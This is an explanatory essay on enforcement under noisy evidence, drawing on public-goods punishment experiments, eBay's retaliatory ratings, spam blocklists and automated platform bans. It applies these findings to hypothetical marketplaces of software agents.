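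With a 10% error rate in the four-person game, at least one member will look like a free rider in 34% of rounds even if everyone contributes everything. If the other three respond with two points each, the accused member loses 19.2 of 32 tokens and the others spend 6. These fines would directly waste about 10 tokens a round on average, or a fifth of the 48 that full cooperation adds. Fines would therefore still be worthwhile if the group kept cooperating. The losses in the experiment were larger relative to the gains, which suggests that people cooperated less than they would have under accurate reports. That fits the deterrence condition, in which wrongful penalties reduce the reward for honesty.

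People also show too little caution when the evidence is poor. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) found in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* that people go on fining others even when they have good reason to doubt what they have been told about them. A rule could require more caution, for instance by allowing punishment only after two bad reports in a row, as tit for two tats does. If errors are independent and an honest member has a 10% chance of being wrongly accused in each round, the chance of being wrongly accused in both rounds of any given pair is 1%.

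### Choosing a system of fines

Perhaps people can avoid these failures if they choose the rules they play under. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) divided 84 participants into populations of 12. Before each of 30 rounds, participants chose between a group whose members could fine and reward one another and a group whose members could do neither. Each token spent on a fine took 3 tokens from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave its recipient 1. Participants avoided the group with fines at first, but by the end almost all had moved there.

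Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). The table gives results for the last round, with contributions out of 20.

| Laboratory | Chose fines and rewards | Contribution, with / without | Earnings, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 93% | 19.3 / 3.2 | 51.4 / 41.9 |
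| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 / 2.1 | 49.1 / 41.3 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 / 1.3 | 45.3 / 40.8 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 / 3.4 | 50.6 / 42.0 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 |
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 / 3.0 | 48.0 / 41.8 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 |

The result met all the criteria for replication in five laboratories. In Warsaw and Oxford, contributions were significantly higher with fines, but earnings were not. Fines raise earnings when the threat is enough and people rarely have to carry it out, but the payoffs suggest that members in these two laboratories were still losing tokens to fines in the last round. In Warsaw, a contribution of 18 tokens each would have earned members about 51 tokens without any fines. They earned 46, so fines cost them about 5 tokens each. The loss was about 6 in Oxford and less than 2 in Zurich.

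People who are free to choose therefore often end up in a system that works. However, these participants saw every contribution correctly, could reward as well as fine each other, and saw the average earnings in both groups before choosing. An operator choosing between two agent marketplaces may not have comparable earnings figures.

Another solution is to give the power to fine to a single authority. This settles who pays for enforcement and means that a free rider can retaliate only against the authority, but it does not improve the evidence about who contributed. In *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (2016), Fischer and colleagues found that when information was unreliable, having a single punisher stopped the fining of apparent cooperators but did not increase cooperation. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (2016), Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni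 let people move between groups with different systems of punishment. The number who chose a central authority depended on the combination of how well they could observe contributions and whether the authority left cooperators unpunished.

### What anger does

In the laboratory, groups overcome the second-order free-rider problem largely because anger leads members to punish free riders. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in an earlier version of their paper, compared their participants with American motorists in the fuel queues of 1979, who fought line-cutters they were unlikely to meet again. Later experiments support the comparison. According to *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (2023), people punish more after experimenters have made them angry, and some studies found that they punish less if they can express the anger in another way. *Dispositional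 free riders do not free ride on punishment* (2018) reports that even people who tend to free ride become angry at low contributors and pay to fine them. These free riders are also angrier than cooperators are at members who contributed more than they did, which may be another source of antisocial punishment.

A software agent that maximizes its operator's profit would not pay to fine a stranger. Revenge on a stranger also requires anger or a programmed substitute for it. An operator could program the agent to punish, and a language model might imitate human punishment without instructions, a possibility researchers have begun to test with the same game. In either case, an operator who notices the expense has a reason to switch the behavior off.

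Much of the other behavior requires only incentives. A selfish agent will contribute more if it expects a fine for holding back. It will retaliate against a partner it expects to meet again if this discourages future fines, which is probably one reason for the counter-fines Nikiforakis observed. It will also fine an honest competitor if that brings in the competitor's customers. Agents without anger therefore lack the main reason to punish cheats at their own expense, but they still have some of the reasons to punish the wrong party.

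A marketplace can motivate enforcement with payment instead of anger. If it charges a compulsory fee on every deal, nobody can leave the cost of enforcement to others. It could also give whoever imposes a fine a share of the money. In the round above, a point against Dan costs 1 token to assign and takes 4.4 tokens from him, so the fine could easily cover its own cost. A point against Ben would also cover its cost, since it takes 2.4 tokens, even though he contributed everything.

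## Retaliatory ratings on eBay

For twelve years, the auction site eBay let buyers and sellers punish each other with public ratings. After a deal, either party could rate the other positive, neutral or negative and add a one-line comment. A trader's score was the number of people who had left a positive rating minus the number who had left a negative one. Ratings were optional, and eBay published each one immediately.

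Publishing ratings immediately favored whoever rated second. Suppose a buyer pays $50 for a camera, finds it scratched and leaves a negative rating. The seller sees it and gives the buyer a negative rating in return, even though the buyer paid. If the seller had already rated the buyer, the buyer could have complained without risking retaliation. Both sides therefore had a reason to wait, and a buyer who feared retaliation could avoid it by not leaving a rating.

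Buyers cared about their own scores partly because many of them also sold. In one eBay sample from *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012), about 65% of traders had both bought and sold.

### Who complained first

Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, examined 36,233 sales from February 1999. Buyers rated the seller in about half of them, and 99.1% of those ratings were positive. When both sides left ratings, they tended to agree. Sellers gave positive ratings to 15,122 of the 15,139 buyers who rated them positively, but to only 35 of the 89 who did not.

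Agreement between buyer and seller ratings doesn't prove retaliation, because a lost parcel can leave both sides angry. The order of the ratings is more informative. Only 0.07% of buyers left a neutral or negative rating when the seller had already rated them positively, compared with 0.81% when the seller waited or never rated them. This difference is still not conclusive, since sellers who rate promptly may also be better at packing and shipping.

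Bolton and colleagues analyzed about 700,000 eBay deals from 2006 and 2007. The correlation between the buyer's and seller's ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. If shared bad experiences explained this agreement, the order shouldn't matter. When both sides complained, the seller did so second more than 85% of the time. Sellers typically took less than a day to answer a negative rating with a negative one, compared with three days to rate a buyer who had left a positive one.

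Sellers were also likely to retaliate. In 2007, they responded to 47% of open negative ratings from very dissatisfied buyers with a negative rating of their own. In Nikiforakis's laboratory groups, only about a quarter of fines led to a fine in return.

### Complaints that nobody made

Even so, both sides complained in less than 1.2% of the deals in which both left ratings. Bolton and colleagues argue that the threat of retaliation did far more damage than actual retaliation, because buyers kept quiet or waited for the seller to rate first. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, cite their earlier finding that buyers became much more likely to leave negative ratings toward the end of the period eBay allowed, when the seller was less likely to respond.

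Nobody can directly count the complaints that buyers withheld, but Dellarocas and Wood (2008) estimated from the pattern of missing ratings that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of deals. In the US sample that Bolton and colleagues collected, about 75% of buyers left a rating and 1.4% of those ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn, so about 1% of deals led to a recorded complaint. These figures suggest that about one dissatisfied buyer in twenty complained. This estimate is very rough, because the two samples come from different years and many mildly dissatisfied buyers wouldn't complain under any system.

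A complaint rate that low would leave many bad sellers with clean records. If each cheated buyer has a 5% chance of complaining, a seller who cheats 20 buyers has a 36% chance of receiving no complaints. When buyers stay silent, they also lower p in the deterrence condition, the probability that the system penalizes a cheat. With p at 5% and no wrongful penalties, the penalty would have to exceed $800 to deter a seller who gains $40 by delivering filler.

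The missing complaints are not a random sample, either. A seller known for retaliating should receive fewer complaints than an equally bad seller who accepts them, and could end up with the better score. This also affects suspensions, since platforms use ratings to decide whom to remove, as Holtz and Fradkin note in *Tit for Tat?*

eBay's formula hid some of the complaints that buyers did make. A seller with 100 positive ratings and no negative ones had a score of 100, and one with 100 positive and three negative had 97. Resnick and Zeckhauser estimated that a buyer's risk of a reported problem was 0.18% with the first seller and 0.53% with the second. Buyers could read the complaints themselves, but eBay offered no way to search for them among the praise.

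### What a first complaint cost

Sellers had good reason to fear a negative rating. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) found that a seller's sales grew 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank 8% a week after it. If those rates held for four weeks, a seller with sales of $1,000 a week would fall to about $716 instead of rising to about $1,216.

Later negative ratings did much less damage than the first and arrived 25% faster. Resnick and Zeckhauser had suggested that buyers might be more willing to criticize a seller whom others had already criticized, which they called stoning. The seller may also have become less careful after losing a spotless record. Cabral and Hortacsu found some support for this: sellers who were about to leave eBay received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. If a marketplace takes away most of a seller's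 reputation after one complaint, it has little left to take away to deter the next offence.

Retaliation also gave sellers leverage, because eBay deleted a pair of ratings if both traders agreed to withdraw them. A seller who received a complaint could leave one in return and offer to withdraw both. eBay meant this option to help settle disputes, but *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) found that it escalated disputes in a laboratory market. Traders distorted their ratings for strategic reasons, trusted each other less and behaved less honestly. *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets* (Bolton, Breuer and colleagues) later found that traders gamed the system less when each could withdraw their own rating without the other's consent. eBay eventually abolished mutual withdrawal.

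### Anonymous stars

In spring 2007, eBay added a second set of ratings that only buyers could give. Buyers awarded one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. Sellers saw only the averages, and only after receiving at least ten ratings. eBay also kept the open two-way ratings.

Bolton and colleagues had advised eBay on the change and compared it with an alternative in which both ratings stayed hidden until the rating period ended. They had 192 students trade in auctions where the seller chose the quality of the goods after the sale. The computer collected payment automatically, so sellers had no legitimate complaints about buyers. The figures are approximate.

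| | Open ratings | Hidden ratings | Open ratings plus stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Change in total gains from trade | n/a | +16% | +27% |

Both alternatives made a good score more meaningful, but the increase in gains was statistically significant only with stars. The experiment may also have overstated the benefit of hidden ratings, because its sellers could not delay a rating's publication while they cheated other buyers.

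On eBay itself, some buyers used the stars to report dissatisfaction that they left out of their open ratings. About 15% of buyers who gave the lowest stars left a positive open rating for the same deal. Sellers gave negative ratings to only 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 47% of buyers who complained openly.

This kind of anonymity might fail in a market of software agents. Suppose a marketplace publishes the number of ratings and their average after every deal. If a seller's average falls from 4.80 after 20 ratings to 4.62 after 21, the new rating was 21 × 4.62 − 20 × 4.80, or about one star. A seller's agent can do this calculation after every sale and identify the buyer who left the rating. The marketplace could prevent this by publishing new ratings in batches.

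### Barring sellers from complaining

In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving neutral or negative ratings for buyers. The company had said in January that buyers were more afraid than ever to leave honest ratings, and that sellers retaliated eight times as often as buyers did.

Klein and colleagues followed about 15,000 users and measured sellers' conduct by the stars buyers gave them. Buyers had already been able to give stars without fear of retaliation for a year, so higher ratings after May 2008 would suggest that sellers were behaving better, provided buyers kept the same standards. The number of ratings did not change substantially, so it is less likely that a different group of buyers was now leaving them.

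The average rose from 4.71 to 4.76 stars. eBay sellers' averages were so close together that this small increase equals a move from about the 40th to the 60th percentile. Sellers who had been below the median gained 0.09 stars and those above it 0.03. Many sellers could probably improve with little effort. In a sample of 470 earlier complaints, 43% mentioned poor communication and 12% slow shipping, although 38% were about goods that never arrived.

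Researchers disagree about why the market improved. Klein and colleagues found no increase in the rate at which sellers left, even among those with low ratings, and no drop in sales among those who stayed. They concluded that existing sellers had changed their behavior. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, studied the same change and attributed 49% to 77% of the improvement to weak sellers leaving or losing market share. Differences in the samples may partly explain the disagreement. Klein and colleagues could analyze only sellers with at least ten star ratings in a year, so weak sellers with fewer sales would not appear in their results.

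If most bad sellers improve once buyers can complain, a marketplace that expels them early loses sellers who would have reformed. If the gain comes from bad sellers leaving, it will last only as long as they cannot easily return under new names.

### Hiding both ratings

The rental site Airbnb kept two-way reviews but hid each one until both parties had submitted theirs. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) reports a large experiment in which some hosts and guests had this system while others saw each review as soon as it arrived. Hiding reviews reduced retaliation and the exchange of favors, and ratings fell. People also wrote more reviews, because they were curious about what the other party had written or because they wanted their own review to become public. But the more candid reviews did not reduce adverse selection, the tendency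 of poor offers to survive because customers can't tell them from good ones.

Students in the laboratory had left fewer ratings when ratings were hidden, so the effect on participation seems to depend on the site. RentACoder, a marketplace for freelance programmers, switched to hidden ratings in 2005. Bolton and colleagues found that the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, which suggests that people had stopped copying or responding to each other's ratings. Programmers received fewer ratings after the switch, and average ratings did not change significantly.

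Hidden ratings need a deadline, or a seller could suppress a complaint forever by never rating the buyer. Until the deadline, the seller can keep cheating buyers who have no warning. RentACoder allowed two weeks. An agent that completes 1,000 deals a day could complete 14,000 in that time, so a marketplace for agents would need a much shorter deadline. Hours or even minutes may be enough, because software can inspect most deliveries immediately.

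### Threats from buyers

The 2008 rule stopped sellers from retaliating against dishonest complaints as well as honest ones. A buyer can now demand a partial refund for a perfectly good camera and threaten a negative rating if the seller refuses. If a first complaint hurts sales as much as Cabral and Hortacsu found, a seller with a spotless record may be better off paying. A rule against such threats is hard to enforce because honest buyers make them too. Zeckhauser mentions threatening a seller with a negative rating over a counterfeit watch, and admits that he does not always carry out such threats.

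It is unclear how common extortion became. In a survey by Bolton and colleagues and eBay, some traders described buyers who used ratings as blackmail or made unfounded complaints. The researchers judged this a much smaller problem than cheating by sellers. But those accounts date from before the 2008 change, while buyers who made such threats still risked a negative rating in return.

One-sided ratings also discard sellers' warnings about buyers. In the 1999 sample, sellers left 353 negative ratings and buyers left 111, and the sellers' most common complaint was that the winning bidder never completed the purchase. eBay could do without most of these warnings because buyers paid before sellers shipped. A seller whose buyer disappeared lost some time and perhaps a fee but still had the goods.

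A service an agent has already performed is different, because the seller can't recover what it spent on computing and may have no other customer for the result. Even with escrow, a dishonest buyer's agent can keep the translation and reject it as filler. If the marketplace copied eBay's 2008 rule, the translator couldn't warn other sellers about that buyer. Hidden two-way ratings, where neither side sees the other's report before submitting its own, would let both report what happened.

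## Shared blocklists against spam

Thousands of mail servers consult the same few lists of suspected spammers and automatically reject email from listed senders, whereas each eBay buyer read a seller's ratings and decided whether to trade. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) traces the practice to 1997, when the engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began sharing a list of internet addresses that had sent them spam.

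Most lists run on the domain name system, or DNS, the internet's directory for turning names into numerical addresses. A check works as follows.

1. A sending server connects from the address 192.0.2.99.
2. The receiving server reverses the four numbers, adds the list's domain name to the end, and looks up the result in the directory as if it were the name of a website.
3. If the sender is on the list, the lookup returns a dummy address, usually 127.0.0.2. Otherwise it finds nothing.
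4. If the lookup finds an entry, the receiving server refuses the message, often quoting the reason that the list's operator has recorded. The sender gets a report that the message bounced.

Many servers check several lists in turn and reject the message at the first match. Others treat a listing as one factor in a spam score.

*HADES Attack* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 190 million bounce reports that a large Chinese email provider received over 15 months. It found 307,244 domains that reject mail using blocklists. More than 90% of these used Spamhaus, an organization that tracks spammers, and about 95% seemed to rely on a single list. The 95% figure may be too high, because a server that stops checking at the first match reports only that list.

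### Getting on and off a list

Much of the evidence comes from traps, though operators also use complaints and mail logs from partner companies. A trap is an email address that looks ordinary but belongs to the list's operator, who has either never given it out or taken it over long after its owner abandoned it. Nobody has a good reason to write to it, so a server that does is probably sending in bulk to addresses collected without permission. Traps also catch some honest mistakes. Customers of the Chinese provider tried to send 187,990 messages to Spamhaus traps during the 15 months, and Li and colleagues found that people often reach a trap by mistyping an address.

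Some blocklist operators list addresses without evidence that those addresses have sent spam. If a few addresses in a range send spam, an operator may list the whole range because it expects the rest to do the same. One provider, Uceprotect, also lists entire networks. This hurts innocent customers who share the range or network with a spammer, but it also gives them a reason to press their hosting company to expel the spammer.

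Getting off a list takes much longer than getting on. In tests by Li and colleagues, new entries took between three minutes and a day to appear and usually expired after 7 to 30 days. Most operators will remove an entry early on request, but this was difficult at 6 of the 29 providers in the study. Three charged a fee of up to $500, and one required the sender to get off 14 other lists first. If two lists each required removal from the other first, a sender on both could never get off early.

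*Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012), also known as RFC 6471, is the nearest thing to a code of conduct for blocklist operators. It records the consensus of an anti-spam research group at a time when more than 700 public lists were operating. The document is not binding, and it lets operators choose any listing criteria they like, provided they publish and follow them. Even "spite listings" of people who have insulted the operator are acceptable if disclosed. Operators must also disclose whether they knowingly list innocent addresses, so that mail administrators can decide whether to accept the collateral damage.

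Under these norms, listings should be temporary, and an operator should answer a removal request within two days and must normally do so within seven. Operators must not charge for removal, which Lewis and Sergeant consider dangerously close to extortion. For lists that detect spam quickly, they favor removing any address on request, without asking questions. An innocent sender can then recover almost at once, while a spammer who resumes sending is soon listed again. This works because such a list only needs to stop spam while it is happening. A marketplace that relies on the size of its penalties to deter cheats could not lift them for everyone who asked.

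Neither blocklist operators nor the email providers that use their lists have a strong incentive to prevent errors, since a wrongly blocked sender is usually not a customer of either. Lewis and Sergeant regard a listing as the operator's opinion and hold mail administrators responsible for acting on it. Some operators take the same view, according to Li and colleagues, but most email providers lack the resources to build their own lists and have to rely on someone else's.

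### Blocked for someone else's spam

A blocklist entry identifies an internet address, and the person using it may not be the one who misbehaved. People in the same household, office or sometimes even neighborhood share an address, and many internet providers reassign addresses regularly. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who was blocked from every website protected by Cloudflare because somebody else using the same address was sending spam.

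To measure how often this can happen, the researchers monitored 151 public lists for 83 days in 2019 and 2020. The lists covered spam and other abuse and contained 2.2 million addresses. The researchers identified shared addresses by finding several people using the file-sharing network BitTorrent from the same address at the same time. To identify reassigned addresses, they searched the logs of measuring devices in volunteers' homes for places where the address changed about once a day.

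| | Shared addresses | Reassigned addresses | All listed addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found on lists | 29,700 | 22,700 | 2.2 million |
| Lists containing at least one | 60% | 53% | n/a |
| Average time on a list | 10 days | 3 days | 9 days |
| Removed within two days | 60% | 77.5% | 42% |

These numbers are minimums, since most shared addresses have no BitTorrent users and most networks have no measuring device. In the worst cases, an address stayed listed for all 44 days of the second monitoring period. Ramanathan and colleagues detected only two users at 68.5% of the shared addresses and fewer than ten at nearly all of them, though the maximum was 78.

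When a listed address is reassigned, the spammer escapes the block and the next customer inherits it. If an address changes hands every day and stays on a list for three, the spammer is blocked for at most one day and later customers for the rest. The spammer also gets a new identity without doing anything. The risk is uneven, because many people keep one address for a long time. Argon, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2010), in *On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts*, followed 1,804 computers for two months and found that over 60% never changed address. Where addresses changed at regular intervals, the typical interval was about 24 hours.

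Large mail servers are shared too. Li and colleagues monitored 50,987 servers that send mail for popular email providers and websites. Within two months, 77% of them had appeared on at least one blocklist and 17% on a Spamhaus list. Some of the servers' customers had probably sent spam, but blocking a server also blocks everyone else who uses it.

Mail administrators know about these errors. In a survey of 65 network operators by Ramanathan and colleagues, 59% used lists to block traffic directly. Of the 34 who answered a further question, 76% thought reassigned addresses made lists inaccurate.

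### What the lists miss

Blocklists also miss a large share of offenders. Deri and Fusco (2023), in *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness*, tested six free security lists on European networks. They counted only obvious scanners (computers that probe a network for weaknesses), such as a computer that contacted at least 128 unused addresses in one day. The best list contained about 50% of the scanners that visited an Italian service provider but only 15% of those that visited a university. In a limited check for wrongful entries, they found no visitors with a clean or nearly clean record on any list. Deri and Fusco concluded that the lists' operators had probably chosen to miss many attackers to avoid blocking innocent visitors.

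Lists can also contradict each other. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) compared three lists of dangerous domain names with a week of lookups by users of a research and education network. The lists had little in common. Of the 1.79 million names that users looked up, one list would have blocked 2,907, another 236 and the third 27. One curator persistently blocked a popular name that another made sure never to block. Plonka and colleagues did not count wrongful entries, which would have been hard because the lists rarely make clear why a name is there and their curators mean different things by "threat".

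In a post to a network operators' mailing list, Levine (2025) gave the list operators' explanation for why errors persist. He wrote that everyone who is listed insists it is a mistake, but some are confused, some think the rules don't apply to them, and often they lie, so real mistakes are hard to recognize among the other complaints.

If every listed sender claims to be innocent, the operator cannot use that claim to distinguish spammers from senders listed by mistake. Suppose a list has 1,000 entries, 20 of them wrong, and all 1,000 senders appeal. A reviewer who recognizes 90% of the real mistakes and believes 5% of the false claims will release 18 innocent senders and 49 spammers. Large platforms face the same difficulty when people appeal account bans. An advantage of automatic expiry is that nobody has to judge the appeals.

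### Lists that block everyone

Running a list is a lot of work, and operators retire or lose interest. Mail servers keep querying their lists anyway, because many administrators never look at their spam filters again after setting them up. To stop this traffic, some operators have made their lists return "listed" for every address. Any server that still relies on such a list then rejects all incoming mail.

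Lewis and Sergeant forbid operators from closing a blocklist by listing everyone. They want operators to announce a closure at least a month ahead and then redirect queries so that lookups become slow but return nothing. Levine once agreed but changed his mind, and he defended listing everyone as a last resort in his January 2015 CircleID essay *When DNSBLs Go Bad*. In his experience, administrators ignore announcements, empty results and long delays, so he argued that something has to force them to fix their software. He had tried it himself on servers that misspelled the name of his own small list, with the message "your mail has been rejected due to sheer incompetence".

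Levine's own examples don't support listing everyone as a way to stop queries to a closed blocklist. Years later, those servers were still sending him queries. AHBL, which many servers had used for over a decade, closed in 2014 and began listing everyone in January 2015 because queries kept coming. As far as Levine knew, that hardly helped either. Administrators will presumably notice if their mail stops completely, so the servers that keep querying probably ignore the responses. Listing everyone would then disrupt the servers that still use the list without stopping queries from the others.

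A blocklist can also block all mail by accident. When the domain name of a closed list expires, a speculator may buy it and direct every lookup to a "for sale" page, which poorly written software mistakes for a listing. Spamhaus' *Your email has bounced back from the recipient* warns that a server that misreads Spamhaus' error codes may treat all mail as listed.

Levine's better solution is for servers to check the lists automatically. By convention, every working list of addresses includes 127.0.0.2 and never includes 127.0.0.1. A server can look up both once a week and stop using any list that returns a wrong answer for either. Agent marketplaces could easily do the same with two fictitious agents, one that is always on the blocklist and one that never is.

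### Attacks through lists and on them

In August 2016, unknown attackers used automated programs to sign up more than 100 government email addresses for huge numbers of newsletters. Spamhaus' *Subscription Bombing* (2016) puts the rate at over 1,000 sign-ups a minute. The newsletters came from legitimate businesses, many of which sent them through large email service providers. The victims' inboxes became unusable. A journalist at Krebs on Security (2016) was also targeted, receiving a new message every two or three seconds.

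Spamhaus responded by listing the largest sources of the mail, including some of the biggest email service providers. To get off the list, a provider had to clean up its subscriptions and secure its sign-up forms. Accounts differ on how much ordinary mail this blocked. Word to the Wise's *Subscription bombing, ESPs and Spamhaus* (2016), written by an email consultant, suggests that many or most of the entries were warnings that blocked no mail. But Krebs on Security reports that the providers' clients had trouble getting their marketing emails delivered. The provider Yesmail also confirms in MarTech's *Marketers, make sure you are not being list-bombed and blocked by Spamhaus* that Spamhaus listed and blocked one of its addresses.

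These providers had not cheated anyone, so they were false positives by the definition used for agent markets. Spamhaus listed them because many newsletters added subscribers without asking them to confirm. That was a fair criticism of some senders, but many lists did ask for confirmation, and those requests alone were enough to flood an inbox. One company sent 81,000 of them to nine addresses in two weeks.

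Still, the listings exposed abuse that more careful enforcement might have missed. Spam filters rely mainly on large numbers of complaints, and this attack severely harmed only a few people. According to Word to the Wise's *Ongoing subscription form abuse* (2016), nobody knew about the abuse until Spamhaus began listing providers, including the company that had sent the 81,000 messages. The providers then shared data and blocked the attackers' sign-ups. Penalizing an innocent party can be useful when only that party can stop the harm, although a warning with a short deadline might have worked as well.

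The attackers in 2016 seem to have wanted to flood inboxes, and the listings were a side effect. An attacker can also get a server listed on purpose. Li and colleagues showed with their own test servers that an outsider could get an innocent mail server onto the lists of 14 of the 29 providers. Other people profit from the fear of being listed. Word to the Wise describes a company that copied real blocklists, sold access to them under its own name and charged senders for removal, though those who paid remained on the original lists.

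Blocklist operators can become targets of the people they list. In March 2013, attackers tried to knock Spamhaus offline with one of the largest floods of junk traffic recorded until then, after it had listed addresses belonging to CyberBunker, a Dutch hosting company. Lewis and Sergeant had advised operators a year earlier to prepare for such attacks. Mail servers reject a message only when a lookup finds an entry, so knocking a blocklist offline lets spam through. Like the single authority in the laboratory groups, a blocklist draws retaliation onto itself, and a volunteer running one on a single server might not be able to keep it running.

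### How one error spreads

A mistaken listing does more harm when other enforcers act on it. Li and colleagues found that four companies managing 51 domain endings, such as .xyz and .online, delete names that appear on blocklists, often within one to five days. The owner then loses its website as well as its email.

A simple calculation shows how far the supply-chain cascades described earlier could spread in an agent marketplace. Suppose that each penalized supplier causes k customers to miss their own deliveries, and that the marketplace penalizes each miss with probability r. One wrongful penalty leads to kr further penalties on average, those lead to (kr)², and so on. If kr is less than 1, the expected total is

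1 + kr + (kr)² + … = 1/(1 − kr).

With k = 3 and r = 0.2, one error produces 2.5 penalties on average, including the first. In the table, k stays at 3 and r varies. All these values are invented for illustration.

| Chance that a miss is penalized (r) | kr | Expected penalties from one error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | no limit |

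The damage rises steeply as kr approaches 1. If a marketplace became stricter about deadlines and raised r from 0.2 to 0.3, each error would lead to four times as many penalties. Above 1, a cascade can keep growing until there are no customers left to affect. With r at 0.4 and misses penalized independently, 56% of cascades still die out by chance, so a marketplace could run for some time before discovering the problem.

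Correct penalties start cascades too, because suspending a real cheat also leaves its customers without deliveries. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, the system penalized 95 defectors and 198 honest agents. If each of those 293 penalties leads, on average, to 1.5 more against honest agents, that adds about 440 wrongful penalties and raises the wrongful share from about two thirds to 87%.

The marketplace can lower r by excusing a missed delivery when its records show that it had suspended the supplier. It can lower k by letting a suspended agent finish its open jobs, unless the agent is doing harm. Penalties that rise with the number of simultaneous faults, like those for Ethereum's validators, would make a cascade worse, because these faults coincide for an innocent reason.

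### One list or many

Suppose each blocklist wrongly includes 2% of honest sellers. If every buyer uses the same list, an honest seller has a 2% chance of losing all its customers. If buyers are spread evenly over 20 independent lists, the seller has a 33% chance of being on at least one, but it loses only 5% of its customers for each list it is on. The expected loss is 2% of customers in both cases. However, a seller can survive losing 5% of its customers, and an honest seller will almost never be on ten independent lists by mistake.

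Smaller losses also limit cascades. A supplier that loses 5% of its customers causes 0.15 missed deliveries instead of 3. If each miss reaches only one list and r is 0.2, kr falls from 0.6 to 0.03, and the cascade almost disappears. But a real cheat on one list can keep cheating the 95% of buyers who use the others.

A buyer can also consult several lists at once. Suppose five independent lists each include half the cheats and 2% of honest sellers.

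| Rule | Cheats rejected | Honest sellers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Use one list | 50% | 2% |
| Reject a seller on any of the five | 97% | 9.6% |
| Reject a seller on at least two | 81% | 0.4% |

Real blocklists differ in quality and are not independent, which weakens the apparently strong case for requiring two lists to agree rather than relying on one. When Deri and Fusco added two other lists to the best one, the share of scanners caught at the service provider rose only from 50.5% to 50.9%. The added lists contained 13.6% and 11.3% of the scanners, and nearly all of those were already on the best list. Requiring two of the three lists to agree would therefore have caught at most a quarter of the scanners. Agreement is also weak evidence when the lists copy from one another or rely on the same informants.

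Email is close to the single-list case, with most blocklist users relying on Spamhaus. A large operator can afford better evidence, and a wrongly listed sender has to make only one removal request. Levine remarks that almost nobody uses badly run lists, so competition provides some quality control. But a mistake by the dominant list affects nearly everyone, and most of its users have nothing to check it against. A buyer's agent could reduce the damage by treating a listing as one factor among several, as some spam filters do. It might require escrow or place a small first order with a listed seller, which would give an honest seller a way to show that the list was wrong.

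## Automated account bans and appeals on large platforms

A large platform such as Amazon or YouTube collects the evidence, judges it, carries out the penalty and hears the appeal itself, whereas blocklist operators leave the blocking to mail servers. A seller who loses an Amazon account loses access to every customer on the site at once.

Josh Dzieza described one such case in The Verge in 2018. Zac Plansky, who sold rifle scopes on Amazon, found one morning that they had received 16 five-star reviews overnight, when they normally got about one a day. He reported the reviews to Amazon, and most disappeared. Two weeks later, Amazon suspended him for manipulating reviews. According to Dzieza, a rival had framed him.

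A suspension like this usually goes through five steps.

1. The platform picks up a signal. Here it was a burst of reviews, many of which described a different scope. Complaints, returns and late deliveries are other common signals.
2. Software combines the signals into a score for how likely it is that the seller broke a rule. Platforms keep the formula secret so that cheats can't work around it.
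3. If the score is high enough, the platform acts, sometimes after a person has looked at the case. Amazon removed Plansky's listings and froze the money in his account.
4. The platform sends a notice. Plansky's said that he had manipulated reviews and could no longer sell.
5. The seller can appeal. Plansky needed weeks to get his store back.

Amazon correctly identified the reviews as fake but was wrong about who was behind them. Anyone can post a suspicious review of someone else's product, so such reviews are poor evidence against the seller. The appeal process also works better for guilty sellers than for innocent ones. Amazon commonly asks suspended sellers for a plan that explains what caused the problem and how they have fixed it, and a seller who did nothing wrong has no misconduct to explain or fix.

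### False complaints

Software can now file false complaints as well as judge them. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes Media Nov Records, a company that fills YouTube with AI-generated videos and sells a tool that files copyright claims automatically. In October 2026, the company claimed to own Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube's automated system removed her video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. Media Nov ignored her but dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter. Its explanation was that the video had received no views, when it had actually received 125,000.

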